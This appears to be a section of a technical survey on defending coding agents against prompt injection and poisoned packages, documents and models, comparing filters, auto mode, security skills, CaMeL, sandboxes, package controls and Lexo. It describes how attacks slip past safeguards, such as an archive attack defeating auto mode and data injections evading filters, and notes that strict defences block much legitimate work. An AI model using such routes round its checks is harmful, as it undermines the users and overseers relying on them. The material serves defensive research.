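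OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an attacking model trained through self-play. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Instructions hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded more often, with average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna had the lowest of these three rates, but it was the only one of five models to follow any of the real GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed.

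In Anthropic's card, an attacker with 15 tries on the fixed attacks also had a 9.2% chance of success against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. That was the lowest rate for any model from a company other than Anthropic, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. These are a competitor's figures, and the other companies' public services may or may not have included extra safeguards. OpenAI's percentages come from different scenarios and attackers, so readers can't rank the three companies from these numbers.

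### Filters, and a classifier that approves actions

A filter examines text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's probes check tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. They cut the stronger attacker's success against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 12.8% chance of success, five attempts would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

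Results on fixed attacks overstate protection because the attacks were already known when the collection was assembled, and developers have had time to train against similar ones. A real attacker can keep changing the text until a version works and publish only that version. Choi and colleagues found that the public filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of 935 ordinary injected instructions (34.9%) and none of 108 data injections, which contain no command to recognise.

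They also tested AlignmentCheck, a filter on the agent's actions. It checks whether each action fits the user's request, so it has little basis for flagging an agent that does the right job with false facts. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through and referred the other 14 to a person. In 13 of those, it gave an unrelated reason, which could have misdirected the reviewer.

False alarms are the main drawback of filtering. Hidden attacks made up about one in 3.3 million of the GitHub items in the census, so a filter that flagged one harmless item in 1,000 would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each attack. A blunter filter strips HTML comments, including a project's own hidden notes.

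Claude Code combines the probes with a second classifier, which blocks tool calls that look dangerous. This combination, called auto mode, became the default on most plans in August 2026 and largely replaces requests for the user's approval. Willison (2026) summarises Anthropic's published evidence for it. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary approval request, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. The study is strong evidence that people approve requests without much thought, but weaker evidence for the classifier, because a classifier that blocked every command, safe or dangerous, would have blocked 100% of them.

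Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attempts at the same scenario are probably similar, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

Later that month, Rehberger reported that his archive attack got past auto mode about 80% of the time. The probes and the classifier are meant to be two separate barriers, but the archive gave the probes no instruction to detect, and the classifier treated the steps that followed as routine work. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it.

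### Security rules in the prompt

A developer who uses a company's model through its interface can't retrain it but can add written rules. This looked unpromising in earlier experiments, where a one-sentence reminder barely reduced the flaws caused by misleading names. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a more thorough approach, using records of known attacks and past failures to generate a security skill, a document that explains how to recognise particular dangers and when to refuse. Skills normally load when a request seems to need them, but an attacker's first message might prevent that. SkillShield therefore puts the whole document in the system prompt before the session starts.

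On RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents, the general-purpose skill cut the success rate of harmful actions from 67.4% to 43.6% across six models. It worked better against requests to write malware, where the average severity fell from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale. Llama Guard 3, a filter that needs a separate 8-billion-parameter model, did about as well on harmful actions, with 42.7% of them succeeding.

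The skill's fixed length is the main constraint, because a document that has to cover every danger can say little about each. When Wu and colleagues wrote a separate skill for each class of attack, attack success fell to 14.5%, but a developer would have to know in advance which class to expect. Putting the class-specific wording more directly into one general skill recovered 59% of the difference. Protection against harmful actions also weakened when the request asked the model to adopt a persona.

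Agents with the skill refused an average of only 0.14% of 731 ordinary software tasks on safety grounds. But the researchers gave the agents task descriptions and counted refusals, without measuring whether the agents finished the work. The skill could therefore make agents worse at ordinary work without raising the refusal rate. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, a strict written policy stopped most attacks but also kept agents from completing much of their legitimate work.

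SkillShield is only indirectly relevant to poisoned material, because RedCode doesn't distinguish instructions in a project file from instructions in the request. RedCode's requests are also more openly harmful than a flawed code sample or a false claim in a manual. A skill that taught an agent to recognise common flaws might help with those, but Wu and colleagues didn't test that use.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

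Training, filters and written rules all rely on a model to judge text correctly. Two designs from 2025 instead limit what the text can affect, whatever the model makes of it. One is CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the report server's address in an online manual, write the download function and run the tests. CaMeL would divide the work as follows:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a plan in the form of a short program: fetch the manual, extract the address, write the function around it, save the file, run the tests.
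2. A quarantined model reads the manual and returns the address. It has no tools, so a command in the manual to upload the developer's passwords leads nowhere.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It attaches a label to each value that records where the value came from, so the address carries the label "from the web".
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might let a web address into a source file but forbid running any command that contains text from the web.

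Labels of this kind are the basis of information-flow control, an old idea in computer security that Costa and colleagues adapted for agents in the same year. A value made from several others takes the most restrictive of their labels:

$$\ell\big(f(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the label of $x$, and $\sqcup$ picks the stricter of two labels. If the agent joins a trusted folder name to a file name from the web, the result counts as untrusted. Labels can also mark secrets, so a value made from a password can't go to an outside server.

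In the design by Costa and colleagues, the main model can change its plan as it works. The harness stores untrusted text in variables, which the model can pass between tools without reading. If the model reads one, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy may stop it from running commands for the rest of the task.

Choi and colleagues later tested CaMeL and other defences against data injection, in which the model mistakes an outsider's text for trusted facts. Their 96 tasks involved email, banking, travel and similar office work, and every agent ran GPT-5.2. The table shows four set-ups.

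| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL's division into two models, without any policy, let through 25.0% of the attacks. The quarantined model could still misread a forged record and return a false value, which the plan then used. The normal setting, which adds labels and a policy, still let through 23.1%, partly because a bug dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. The strict setting also tracks indirect influence. For example, if the plan takes a different route when the manual mentions a new version, the manual's author has influenced the plan even though no text was copied. This setting stopped every attack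 but left the agent unable to do most of its work.

The lighter defence in the table adds an unpredictable suffix to the names of trusted fields so that outsiders can't imitate them. It adds little overhead, but an outsider can still slip a false entry into a list that the agent adds up. In a separate test on models running outside an agent, Choi and colleagues also tried removing quotation marks and brackets from outsiders' text. That stopped most forgeries but, with one common data format, reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%. It would suit a coding agent even less, since code is full of these characters.

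### What separation can't keep out

CaMeL works best when an agent needs only a small, definite fact from a document, but coding agents often need much more. Suppose the manual explains how to log in to the report server, and its sample function skips the certificate check. The quarantined model returns the sample, labelled as coming from the web. The agent can't use the manual if the policy keeps such code out of the project, but allowing the code also lets in the flaw. The program is then unsafe even though CaMeL has worked as intended, since no command in the document influenced the agent's decisions.

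When an agent has to implement a research paper, labels also can't be used to distinguish a correct formula from one with a missing condition, since both come from the same source. That requires checking the formula itself, through testing, a proof or review by an expert.

Labels might still help a reviewer. If the harness kept them after the agent finished, it could mark the lines that depend on outside text and name the page behind each one. Reviewers could then focus on those lines and trace flaws more easily. This idea is untested, and in a coding task the labels might spread to almost everything, because the agent reads existing code, issues and error messages before writing any code.

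### Sandboxes and restricted network access

A sandbox is a sealed-off environment, such as a container or virtual machine, where the agent can access only the files and services it needs for the job. After the attack on auto mode, Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network connections, monitoring them and keeping login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. Willison agrees that this is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

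An attacker can't steal a secret that the sandbox doesn't contain, whether through an injected command, a malicious package or a backdoor in the model, so the argument for sandboxes doesn't depend on a success rate. Sandboxing is therefore one of the few defences that work against hijacked actions from every entry point.

A sandbox's protection depends on its network rules, though. An agent that installs packages has to reach a registry, and most also need GitHub. The Nx malware posted its victims' secrets in public GitHub repositories, so a rule that allowed GitHub would have left that route open to any secret inside the sandbox. Tight rules also take time to maintain, because somebody has to add each new server that a legitimate task requires. Progent restricts an agent's tool calls rather than sealing off the machine, but its results show how hard such rules are to write, since more than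 a fifth of the data injections still got through.

A sandbox can't contain a steered program that the developer deploys elsewhere, but restrictions on the finished program can limit some of the damage. For example, if the download function may contact only the report server, a hidden instruction to send each report to a stranger will fail. The same restriction would not help with the missing certificate check, because that program contacts the server it should.

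### Controls on packages

Developers had ways to control packages before coding agents existed. The simplest is to install only from an approved registry, which works only if the agent can't add another source. A separate program can also check each package's name, source and version before installation, as Bagmar and Saraf's program did.

Pinning fixes the exact version of each package, ideally with a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. A project that has pinned a safe version won't pick up a malicious one released later. The installer has to compare the fingerprint with what it downloads, a step missing from the agents affected by Plugin4Shell. A project that has pinned a vulnerable version will also keep installing it until somebody changes the setting.

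A waiting period blocks any release younger than a set age, for example one day. A one-day wait would have protected users from the malicious Nx and Cline releases, which were available for only hours. It would probably not have protected them from the compromised Amazon Q extension, because that tampering took much longer to discover. The method depends on somebody else finding the malware during the wait. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes exceptions, and an attacker could obtain an exception by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix.

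Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of which source code and build system produced a package. It could have exposed the Cline release, which someone published with a stolen token, if Cline's releases normally carried such a record and users' software required it. In the Amazon Q case, the malicious code was in the official source and Amazon's own process built the release, so the signed record would have been genuine. Likewise, a signature on a model's weights can show that nobody else has altered the model since its publisher signed it, but not that the training data was clean.

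### Rebuilding a package from its behaviour

A developer who distrusts a package could also replace it. *Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) writes a new version of a package from observations of what the old one does. A language model reads each function in the package and proposes inputs intended to run as much of its code as possible. Lexo runs the original on those inputs in isolation and records the outputs. The model then writes a new function from these input-output pairs, without access to the original code. Lexo tests the new function on every pair, allows up to three revisions, and then runs the original developers' tests.

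One example is flatmap-stream, a malicious JavaScript package that stole from Bitcoin wallets but became active only inside one wallet program. Lexo collected 13 pairs, and collecting them ran 74% of the package's code without setting off the theft. The rebuilt package matched all 13 pairs, passed the five available tests, and contained no trace of the malware. The process took about ten minutes and cost ten cents.

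Random tests almost never reach a rare trigger. This usually helps the attacker, but here it helps the defender, because behaviour that never appears in the examples cannot get into the new code. Lexo removed the malicious behaviour from every attack in its ten security cases, some taken from real incidents and some made for the test. Asking GPT-5 mini to clean the original source worked on the simplest packages, but the model left in malicious code that looked like normal practice.

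The system also correctly rebuilt 86 of 147 harmless packages and reported failure on the rest. Packages took about half an hour each on average. The number rebuilt rose from 3 with Mistral 7B to 59 with GPT-4o and 86 with GPT-5 mini, so current models would probably rebuild more. GPT-5 mini may have rebuilt some packages from memory, because it reproduced 27 correctly even without the examples.

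Lexo also handles only packages that compute a result, typically in no more than about 150 lines. It rejects any that use files, the network or the clock, so it couldn't rebuild the package that the download function needs. If a package returns wrong answers on ordinary inputs, Lexo will copy them. Lamprou and colleagues state this limit, which is similar to CaMeL's, since a defence that preserves what a source appears to provide will also preserve any flaws in it. Lexo also relies on the model that rewrites the package, so a poisoned model could add a new flaw.

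### Coverage of the four entry points

The second column of the table gives measured effects, and the last four give expected effects based on how each defence works. "Actions" means the defence should prevent or limit some hijacked actions but not flaws in the code. "Commands" means it should stop some injected instructions but not false claims or bad examples.

| Defence | Measured effect | Poisoned model | Dependencies | Documents | Test data |
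|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | For Fable 5.1 with its fallback model, success within 15 fixed attacks was 1.0%; a trained attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts | None | Commands in manuals and skills | Commands | Commands |
| Injection probes | Cut the trained attacker's success to 12.80% | None | Commands in manuals and skills | Commands | Commands |
| Auto mode | 0 of 720 attempts succeeded; a later attack worked about 80% of the time | Actions | Actions | Actions | Actions |
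| SkillShield | Harmful actions fell from 67.4% to 43.6% on direct requests | Little | Perhaps actions | Perhaps actions | Perhaps actions |
| CaMeL, strict setting | Data injection fell from 49.1% to 0%, and completed tasks from 86.5% to 36.5% | None | Little once a package's code runs | Actions | Actions |
| Sandbox and network limits | None; the case rests on design | Actions | Actions | Actions | Actions |
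| Check of package names, sources and versions | Caught 10 of 11 traps | Wrong package choices | Wrong names, sources and versions | Wrong package choices | Wrong package choices |
| Pinning, waiting periods and signed provenance | None; the case rests on past incidents | Later changes to signed weights | Many tampered releases | Little | Little |
| Lexo | Removed the malware in its test cases and rebuilt 86 of 147 harmless packages | None | Hidden side effects in small packages | None | None |
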